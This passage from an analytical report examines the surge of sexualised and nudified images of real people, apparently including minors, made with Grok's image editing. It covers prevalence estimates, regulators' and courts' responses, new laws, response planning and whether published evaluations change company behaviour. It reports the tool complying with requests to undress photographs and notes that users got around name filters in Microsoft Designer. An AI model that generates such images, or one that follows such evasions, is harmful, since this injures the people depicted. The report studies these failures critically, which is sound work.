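| AI Forensics | 20,000 images that Grok made from 25 December to 1 January | 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger; 30 images showed "young or very young" women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes |
| A separate analysis | Grok's output over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour |
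| AI Forensics | 800 items recovered from Grok's website and app | Almost 10% showed photorealistic, very young people in sexual activity |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | An estimate for the surge as a whole | About three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children |

Reuters' count is equivalent to about 610 attempts an hour, give or take roughly 20% for chance. The 24-hour analysis found an hourly rate eleven times as high. Chance can't explain a gap that large. The gap probably comes from different definitions, since Reuters counted one kind of request and the other analysis counted every sexually suggestive picture. The other analysis also took place three days later, when the story was in the news around the world.

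If Grok had made 6,700 such pictures an hour for the two weeks before the first restriction, the total would have been about 2.25 million (6,700 × 24 × 14). That is close enough to the estimate of three million to make it believable, but not to confirm it, because the hourly rate comes from a single day that may not have been typical.

The figure for children is less certain than the total because images that appeared to show children were a small share of it. If an estimate of 23,000 came from finding 100 such images in a random sample, sampling error alone would mean the true number could plausibly be from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age could matter more, since reviewers can't verify the age of a person in an altered photograph, and mistaking many 19-year-olds for 17-year-olds would inflate the count. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual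 abuse. "About 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children" would be safer, because the estimate could be too high or too low and the legal definition of abuse material varies between countries.

AI Forensics found 30 pictures of young women or girls among the 20,000 in its large collection, or 0.15%, while the most disturbing category made up almost 10% of its smaller collection. These figures don't show that Grok's website was dozens of times worse than X, because the two categories are different and the smaller collection contained only what somebody had managed to recover. The 10% also can't be scaled up to all the pictures made on the website. However, even a non-random collection can show that a safeguard failed. On 14 January Musk said he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, and one confirmed example would show that such images existed.

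All these counts are of pictures, not people, so three million pictures could involve a few thousand victims or many more. X and xAI are best placed to work out the number of victims from their own records.

### The countries that blocked Grok

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January. Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines on 16 January. These were the fastest forceful responses, because a communications ministry that can order a block doesn't have to wait for a long investigation.

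The blocks ended quickly as well. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, when xAI committed to removing specific tools. Malaysia restored access after 12 days because X had announced additional safety measures, and Indonesia restored it after 22 days. Three days after Malaysia's decision, CBS reported that the promised restriction on X didn't fully work. That result may not apply to Malaysia, since a provider can filter requests differently in each country, but a government can run its own test. If officials had tried 300 times to undress photographs of consenting adults and failed every time, they could have concluded from the 3/n rule that the success rate was probably below 1%. A few officials could have done this in a couple of days.

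A national block also protects fewer people than it seems to. It makes Grok harder to use inside the country, but someone abroad can still take an Indonesian woman's photograph from her public profile and edit it. The block is mainly useful for bargaining, because the company loses users. A government that lifts it in return for a promise gives up that leverage before it knows whether the company will keep its word.

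Japan responded quickly but achieved little because officials had no power to enforce their request. They summoned X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January and asked for improvements, but had received no answer more than a week later. They could threaten only non-binding guidance, because Japan's AI law contains no penalties.

### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). When X announced its second restriction, Ofcom called this "a welcome development" but continued its investigation.

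On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of a gap in the Online Safety Act's coverage of chatbots. It could examine how images spread on X, but it had little power over the Grok website and app, which the January restrictions had not covered.

According to Digital Policy Alert, which keeps a dated list of regulators' actions, Ofcom planned a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok for February and March, using its own accounts and devices. This was sensible, but X had already restricted the tool twice by then, so the audit can't show how Grok behaved in December. For that, Ofcom needs records from X, which it began demanding under its legal powers in the week after it opened the case.

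Nine months later, Ofcom had reached no finding. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, narrows the case to illegal content. Ofcom had discovered that users who had not proved their age could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom set aside the questions about protecting children without deciding whether X had broken the law. X's fix is the clearest improvement Ofcom has described in the case, but Ofcom says the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

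If Ofcom concludes that X probably broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and consider X's reply before it can impose a fine. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order advertisers, payment companies or internet providers to cut off a service, and the court can do so on an interim basis. This is the closest thing Ofcom has to an emergency power, but the court can use it only for ongoing failures and only to prevent significant harm. X's announcement that it had fixed the problem, true or not, probably made such a case harder to bring.

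Ofcom defends its pace by arguing that a decision must be fair to survive a challenge. This is reasonable for a large fine, but less convincing as a reason for publishing so little along the way. Ofcom could have reported what its own accounts could and couldn't make Grok do without ruling on whether X had broken the law. The October update contains nothing about the audit's results.

### The European Commission and the privacy regulators

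The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. According to the law firm RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, this took away national regulators' power to act on the same suspected breaches under the Digital Services Act. This prevents 27 countries from reaching different decisions, but everyone has to wait for the Commission's. By 3 December it had not reached one, although it had shown it was willing to penalise X by fining it €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules.

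Vergnolle thinks the case will depend largely on whether X should have included Grok in its risk reports. She found that the companies offer Grok in three variants, and argues that it is either part of X's service or a "related system", which the law also covers. X could reply that Grok's website and app belong to a different service, but that argument would be weak for the editing feature inside X itself. If the Commission accepts Vergnolle's view, a large platform will no longer be able to leave an AI tool out of its risk assessment just because a sister company developed it.

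An identifiable person's photograph is personal data, so privacy regulators can ask whether a generator had any right to process it, even if nobody shared the result. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation into the development and use of Grok on 3 February. It is also asking whether the companies had appropriate safeguards against harmful pictures. Ireland's data protection regulator opened its own investigation later that month.

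Canada's Privacy Commissioner announced a finding on 11 June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. The finding took about five months and came while Ofcom and the European Commission were still gathering evidence.

| Who acted | First formal step in 2026 | Main power | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines | 10–16 January | Blocking access | Blocks lifted within 5 to 22 days |
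| Ofcom | 12 January | Fines; court orders in serious cases | No finding |
| European Commission | 26 January | A binding decision, with fines | No decision |
| French prosecutors | Search of X's Paris offices on 3 February | Criminal investigation | Musk did not attend a hearing on 20 April |
| Canada's Privacy Commissioner | Finding announced on 11 June | Investigation under privacy law | Found a violation |
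| Virginia and Oregon | Lawsuits on 23 November | Penalties and court orders | No ruling yet |

Police in Ireland had 244 investigations open by early March, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material.

### Are the users responsible?

In January an X spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In November the company, by then renamed, said that people who try to make such pictures should face prosecution, and that it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". AsiaOne reports that the company has sued at least three users in US federal courts.

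Users bear some of the responsibility. They choose the photograph and type the request, and since 6 February it has been a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to request one. Some users also work hard to defeat safeguards, and no provider stops all of them.

The company's explanation, that users change tactics to get around its filters, fits the tricks users traded later better than it fits the original failure in December, when Grok obeyed the plain request "put her in a bikini." Lawsuits against users also come one at a time and after the harm, and three of them do little about an estimated three million pictures, whereas the company can switch the feature off for everybody in an afternoon.

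The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon blame the product's design. Virginia's complaint alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) similarly accuses the companies of knowingly designing the product without obviously necessary safeguards. No court has ruled on these allegations. Both complaints draw heavily on news reports, so they are not independent confirmation of those reports.

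Virginia seems to overstate its case when it argues that most major developers designed their products so that people could not make sexualised pictures with them. In OpenAI's own tests, a small share of deliberately provocative prompts still got violating pictures past its safeguards. A fairer comparison would be to give Grok and its competitors the same simple requests on the same day and count how many each one fulfilled.

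The part of Virginia's case that matters most for updates is its allegation that X made false or misleading statements in January about stopping the edits. Both states are suing under consumer protection laws, and Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. The court will need the exact wording of the announcement and good evidence of what still worked on each route that day. The companies could argue that they had promised a change only on X. That would account for the tests of the website and app, but not for the report that verified users of X could still make the pictures. Any provider that announces a fix would be wise to keep dated test results for every route the announcement covers.

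People in the pictures have sued too. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, filed a case in New York on 15 January over fake sexualised images of her. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, seeking damages and an immediate order to stop Grok producing such images. In June the British MP Jess Asato sued for misuse of private information. People who sue don't have to wait for a regulator, and they can seek compensation, which a regulator's fine would not give them. But they have to prove where the picture came from, which is fairly easy when Grok's own account posted it and much harder when someone made it in the app and passed it around a school.

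### New laws on undressing tools and removal

The EU's ban on undressing tools has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. EU negotiators agreed on it in May as part of a package of changes to the AI Act. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) notes that the Commission had proposed the package in November 2025, shortly before the surge. Using a bill already under way probably saved a lot of time.

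The EU ban on "nudification" apps also covers systems released without reasonable safeguards (Law Society of Ireland, 2026, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*). Suitable safeguards include safe prompt design and abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*).

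The ban may not cover the most typical Grok picture. Faisal describes it as applying to realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity. A picture of a woman whom Grok has put in an ordinary bikini may fall outside both descriptions, however humiliating it is. Canadian MPs faced the same problem. They amended a criminal law bill to include "nearly nude" images, but voted down a proposal to cover sexualised or humiliating pictures more generally, such as those that add transparent swimwear or bruises. An evaluator should report pictures of nudity, near-nudity and degrading poses separately, because the law may treat them differently and a provider could block nudity while still allowing the other two.

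Enforcement has barely begun. A day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing websites. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reported that the Commission had also demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta, which help people find such tools, about how they keep these apps from spreading. An app store can remove an app much faster than a regulator can fine a developer in another country, though it can do little about a website.

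Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or only better enforcement of existing ones. Stronger enforcement might well have been enough to deal with Grok on X, but it would have done little about a small undressing website, which has no duty to assess systemic risks.

Other new rules cover existing images. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the US and the UK now require platforms to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours, whereas EU law sets no fixed deadline. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

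A deadline for removal helps the person in a picture, but it doesn't slow the image generator. At the rate measured in early January, Grok would have produced more than 320,000 sexualised pictures in 48 hours. Somebody also has to find and report each picture. Shultz and colleagues criticise EU rules for leaving this work to victims, and note that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU.

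Their own study gives some idea of how hard the searching is. They looked for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for such material, and concluded that about one in six of the women was "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The words "associated with" matter because they found live manipulated pictures of only eight members, all women. Another 22 appeared on pages that placed a link to an undressing tool beside a politician's biography or portrait. Many other results were search index entries for pages that may have lost their content or never had any. The links to undressing tools are still threatening, but they need a different remedy, because a takedown request can only remove a picture that already exists, and preventing new ones requires action against the tool.

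### How Microsoft changed Designer

In January 2024, fake sexual pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. 404 Media traced some of them to an online group whose members used Microsoft Designer, a free image generator. Designer blocked her name, so the members changed how they wrote it. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the explicit pictures, but it strengthened Designer's safeguards within days, and 404 Media found that the tricks it had reported no longer worked.

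Microsoft treated the misuse as a fault in its product even though users had clearly tried to get around the rules and the company had not confirmed every detail of the reports. xAI waited far longer. The first restriction listed above came more than seven months after the first reports about Grok, and it left most of the routes open.

Microsoft had an easier problem with Designer, because its users were describing a famous person in words, and a provider can block the best-known names and their variations. Grok's users supplied a photograph, which might show anybody, and a filter for names like Taylor Swift's doesn't protect a woman known only to her colleagues. To protect her, the provider has to refuse this kind of edit for every real person, even though this will annoy some users who want to try on swimwear in a picture of themselves.

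### What a response plan needs

A provider should write its response plan before it launches a feature, because it will have very little time to write one afterwards. At 6,700 an hour, each day of delay would have meant about 160,000 more pictures.

The plan should begin with a way to undo the change. For Grok, this would have meant one switch that disabled edits to photographs of people in Grok's replies, X's "Edit image" feature, the website and the app. Returning to the previous model or filter would not have been enough, since Grok was already undressing people in May. The provider therefore needs to know which earlier setup was safe, or be ready to turn the feature off completely. It should also save the faulty version, the system prompt and the request logs before anyone changes them.

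The next step is to test whether the switch worked. Someone should try all four routes from both a free and a paid account, eight combinations in all, within the hour. If the provider later wants to bring the feature back with better filters, it needs a much larger test. Even if all 300 attempts for each combination failed, or 2,400 in all, 160,000 attempts a day by users could still produce up to 1,600 pictures. If 3,000 attempts per combination all failed, that upper limit would fall to about 160. The requests should mix the wording that abusers used with new wording.

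The provider also has to tell people what happened. A useful notice states when the problem began, which routes the provider has closed and when, and what it has not yet fixed. A notice in January saying "Users can no longer do this on X, but we are still working on the app" would have been embarrassing, but more useful to Malaysia's regulator than a general assurance. X could also have contacted many of the people in the pictures directly, because when Grok's edit appeared as a reply to the original photograph, X would know whose account had posted that photograph. Those people could then have asked for removal without searching for the pictures themselves.

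None of this happens quickly unless one person has the authority to order it. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while an estimated 83.5 million people a month were using Grok by the end of that year. A team that small can't watch a product around the clock, and it may hesitate to switch off a feature that its chief executive is promoting. The plan should name a person who can disable the feature without asking the people responsible for its growth. It should also set a trigger that doesn't depend on press coverage, such as a sudden rise in requests to change what someone in a photograph is wearing. The person named also needs a deputy on duty over the holidays, since the Grok surge began in the last week of December.

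## Whether publishing evaluations changes what stakeholders do

Publishing a careful, independent test of an update does not necessarily make anyone safer. Wu and colleagues, who compared three versions of Stable Diffusion, wrote that the transparency of their comparison "may raise the awareness of societal and ethical responsibilities among stakeholders" who implement and distribute updates. They presented this as a belief. Their study measured the generated images and did not examine what Stability AI, model-sharing sites or users did after reading the results.

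Several things have to happen before a published evaluation protects anyone:

1. A provider or an outside tester publishes the result.
2. Somebody who can act on it reads it.
3. The reader comes to see the risk differently.
4. The reader makes a different decision, such as delaying a release or choosing another model.
5. Fewer people suffer harm.

Publishing an evaluation can sometimes change what a company does even if the company already knew about the fault. A company may know about a fault for months and fix it only when its customers find out. xAI first restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026, more than seven months after the reports but soon after the worldwide publicity began.

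### A test from face classification

The nearest direct test concerns software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. In May 2017, for an audit called Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. They sent the companies the results in December and named them publicly in February 2018.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same politicians' faces, which nobody had given to the companies. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The gap in the table is the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates among four groups (darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men).

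| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | about 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | about 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | about 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5 points |

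All three named companies released new versions within seven months of receiving the results. Error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had shown to be worst served, and fell less for other groups. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates. This is good evidence that the audit influenced what they did.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence of how much the audit changed, because nobody tested those two companies in 2017. Amazon's product might have started out worse and improved just as quickly. The auditors had also chosen the first three companies partly for their market share, so those companies may have had more money or more reason to improve. Kairos had responded publicly to the first audit despite not being included, so it is a poor example of a company that wasn't exposed to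 the publicity.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of publicity from that of the earlier private warning. IBM released its new version after 66 days, apparently counting from the December notice. The release would then have come only two weeks after the first press coverage. Its engineers had therefore probably started work before the public knew about the problem, though IBM knew that publication was coming.

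A similar study of image generators could avoid most of these problems. A tester could measure ten generators, choose five at random to name publicly, and measure all ten again after their next update. If publicity made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 252 chance that the five named generators were the five that improved most. The tester should report serious faults privately to all ten providers, so that the study measures the effect of publicity alone. No published study seems to have done this.

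Companies that make image generators may well respond less to publicity than the makers of face classifiers did. Each photograph in a gender classifier's test has a right answer, and fixing the errors on darker-skinned women made the whole product more accurate, which customers want. A company that blocks its image generator from undressing people loses some customers. Some users also look for ways around each fix, whereas nobody was trying to make Microsoft's classifier fail.

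IBM's response, at 66 days, was the fastest of the three, but OpenAI released its last two image models only 57 days apart. A provider that took as long as IBM could release a new version before it fixed the fault in the old one.

Publishing evaluations may also lead companies to fix only what auditors measure. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task for which both had released updates after a public audit. A provider that expects outsiders to count nude pictures may likewise work on nudity and neglect forged documents. Lower error rates also don't establish that fewer people were harmed, since more accurate face software can make surveillance easier.

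### Disclosure rose and then fell

Companies can't learn much from each other's evaluations if they stop publishing them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large, general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their products. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

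Scores fell partly because the index changed. Only nine questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and several others became stricter. The set of companies also changed. But seven of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions scored lower in 2025, and some no longer disclosed things they once had. For example, OpenAI had once explained how its reviewers and automated systems found misuse and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. In the system card for its 2025 model o3, the index's researchers found little more than a statement that the model could refuse to start the image tool.

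Midjourney's V7 was the only dedicated image generator among the 13 models in the index. It tied with xAI's Grok 3 for the lowest score, 14 out of 100, and got no points for disclosures about the model's risks or about training meant to reduce them. It got two of the five points for measures outside the model, a category that includes ways to detect generated content and guidance on responsible use. Midjourney published a change log, as every company did, but not a policy on how it numbers and retires versions. Stability AI, which had scored well above average in 2023, did not reply to the researchers in 2025, and Adobe declined to take part. The index contains very little information about image generators, mainly because their developers have disclosed so little.

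Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because good results on capabilities help sell a model, while disclosing its risks could help someone sue the company. When other researchers interviewed developers about missing evaluations, the developers described similar commercial motives. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also notes that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, even as documented incidents increase.

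### What a reader can find

People who download an open-weight model are most likely to learn about its risks from the model card, a documentation page that accompanies the files. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted about 1.25 million cards on Hugging Face, the largest site for such models. About a third of models had no card, and the median card had roughly 238 words.

Few of these cards contain original information about risk. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 450,000 cards and found that 14% mentioned risks. Of those, 96% used text copied from other cards. That left 2,672 distinct risk sections, or about one for every 170 cards.

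Copied warnings are a particular problem for updates. Someone who adapts a model often starts from the original's model card, and the warning copied from it may still be true. But a reader can't learn from it what the adaptation changed, such as whether the new version generates nudity more readily.

Popular models tend to be better documented. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular model cards. One of the 12 was the card for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which covered misuse, limitations and bias. People used that model to make fake nudes despite the published warning.

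Readers often lack the information they need to check a provider's figures. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for AI models of many kinds, and 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. A careful buyer should therefore treat a single published score as provisional, even when nobody has been dishonest.

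The length of a published evaluation also matters. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card with a full report on an AI system, using 235 responses from developers, compliance experts and members of the public. All three groups preferred the card, including 58% of the developers and experts. Providers could therefore put the comparison between the old and new versions of an image generator on one page and the detailed counts in an appendix.

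### What people do after reading

Rao and colleagues also ran the most relevant experiment on decisions. They asked 38 AI developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two models for a media company. The participants then read about an incident involving that kind of system, along with risk information about both models, and could change their choice. Each person did this twice, once with the risk sections from ordinary model cards and once with longer reports generated by *RiskRAG*, the researchers' own software.

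Most developers and designers switched to the other model after reading either the ordinary cards (76% and 62%) or the new reports (82% and 70%). The difference amounts to about two developers and three designers, too few to draw a conclusion from. The new reports more clearly improved people's reasoning, as both groups named more risks and explained their choices better.

The high rate of switching doesn't mean that three-quarters of developers would change models at work after reading a card. The researchers deliberately chose models of similar quality, so participants lost nothing by switching. They also paid participants to read, and then asked them to reconsider. The incident may have had more effect than the documentation, because one of the two incidents involved software that had labelled a Black couple as "gorillas". The study had no group that read only the incident, so the two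 effects can't be separated.

Developers and media professionals also became less confident in their choices after reading. This may be good if they had been overconfident, and many participants wrote more cautiously about what they would need to check. However, a cautious written answer is weak evidence that someone would delay a launch.

A warning during use may influence people more than a document they have to look for. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics. People who saw the warnings rated the chatbot's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among those who didn't. They still trusted its advice less than the other group did after the researchers told both groups the chatbot's real incentive. But the warnings were about what the chatbot was doing to the user at that moment, while an image generator's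 safety card mostly concerns harm to other people.

The models in the *RiskRAG* experiment turned pictures or speech into text. No published experiment seems to have asked people to read a safety evaluation of an image generator and then decide whether to release, buy or use the generator. No study appears to have followed the whole chain from a published evaluation of an image generator to a fall in the number of people harmed.

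### Arguments against disclosure

Some critics expect disclosure to become box-ticking, and the copied risk sections on Hugging Face are strong evidence for their view. Templates can encourage this but don't have to. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave companies examples of good answers. IBM copied the format of almost every one, but still published separate scores for seven kinds of harm, including explicit content and violence. Readers can quickly spot filler by checking whether a paragraph could also describe the previous version, in which case it gives no information about the update.

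Companies can also choose a flattering measure. After Gender Shades, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, but the follow-up audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. The provider of an image generator could similarly leave out the requests that its filters classified with the least confidence. The best protection is for somebody else to repeat the test. In IBM's case, the gap became known because outsiders had their own figure and IBM had explained its method.

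A more difficult objection is that publication may make companies less honest. An engineer who knows that a lawyer or journalist will read a test report may describe failures vaguely, or avoid running the test. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented. The incentives are also unfair to candid companies, because critics can quote the failure rates that OpenAI publishes but have nothing to quote from Midjourney, which received no points for risks.

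Confidential reporting to a regulator would solve part of this problem, as would the legal protection some researchers have proposed for honest self-reporting. Buyers and journalists can help by treating a missing figure as worse than a mediocre one. These measures don't fully remove the conflict, because people who were harmed need evidence of what the company knew. Protection for honest reporting should therefore not stop them from suing over the harm itself.

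An evaluation can also help people who want to cause harm. Wu and colleagues restricted access to their dataset for this reason, though they planned to share their code and prompts responsibly. Comparing versions of open-weight models carries an extra risk, because people can use a table showing that version 1.5 generates the most nudity to choose which file to download. This risk is probably small, since people who trade such pictures can test the versions themselves.

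Companies sometimes exaggerate the danger of disclosure. Anthropic and Google cite trade secrets or security when they leave some of the index's questions unanswered, yet both disclose how they protect their models from theft. If they can safely describe those protections, they can probably publish failure counts safely too.

### Voluntary disclosure, public naming and legal duties

Voluntary disclosure works best when its readers can switch to another company. In the 2025 index, the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sold mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build on a model. Wan and colleagues think this gives such sellers more reason to be open. Midjourney sells mainly to consumers, and the people shown in its users' pictures may not be customers. Market pressure alone is therefore unlikely to produce good safety reports on image generators.

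The evidence for public naming is better. It includes *Actionable Auditing* and the case of Twitter's picture-cropping tool, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes. Outside researchers and Twitter's own staff found that the tool favoured white faces, and Twitter stopped using it for most previews. That is a stronger response than lowering an error rate, though cropping was easy to give up because Twitter could show the whole picture instead.

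The index itself names companies, and it has led them to disclose more. When the researchers sent out draft scores in 2025, companies clarified or added to their answers on about 19 questions each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they prevent theft of their models, some for the first time because the index included a question about it. But a company can get used to a low score, especially if its customers never hear about it, and the number of companies willing to prepare their own reports fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025.

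Evaluators who test products and name the companies behind them also need someone who can make those companies respond. Raji and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and reviewed 390 audit tools. Many of the tools helped with setting standards or running evaluations, but they often did too little to help auditors hold companies accountable. Someone testing an image generator might get further by sending the results to a regulator, an app store or a large business customer as well as publishing them.

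The evidence on legally required disclosure is the thinnest. Companies that had signed the EU's code for general-purpose models, at least in part, scored 11.2 points higher on the index than those that had not, but this doesn't show that the code made them more open. The code came out midway through the scoring, penalties under the AI Act were not due until August 2026, and more open companies may have been more willing to sign. The signatories included xAI, which scored 14, while AI21 Labs scored 66 without signing. Wan and colleagues did find one change in substance, as Google added harmful manipulation, a risk named in the code, to its safety framework. One of the index's leaders helped write the code, which is a possible source of bias in their account of its influence.

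Unlike the other two approaches, a legal duty applies to companies that don't answer researchers' emails. It can also require companies to disclose figures they would otherwise leave out, such as the old version's results on the same test. For now, an evaluator who wants to influence a provider should probably name it publicly alongside several competitors in the same test, after warning it privately and setting a fixed publication date. The evaluator should also promise a retest that includes some new prompts.

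Researchers could find out whether new disclosure laws work by testing the same providers before and after each duty takes effect. They would need to collect the earlier results before the providers retire the old versions.
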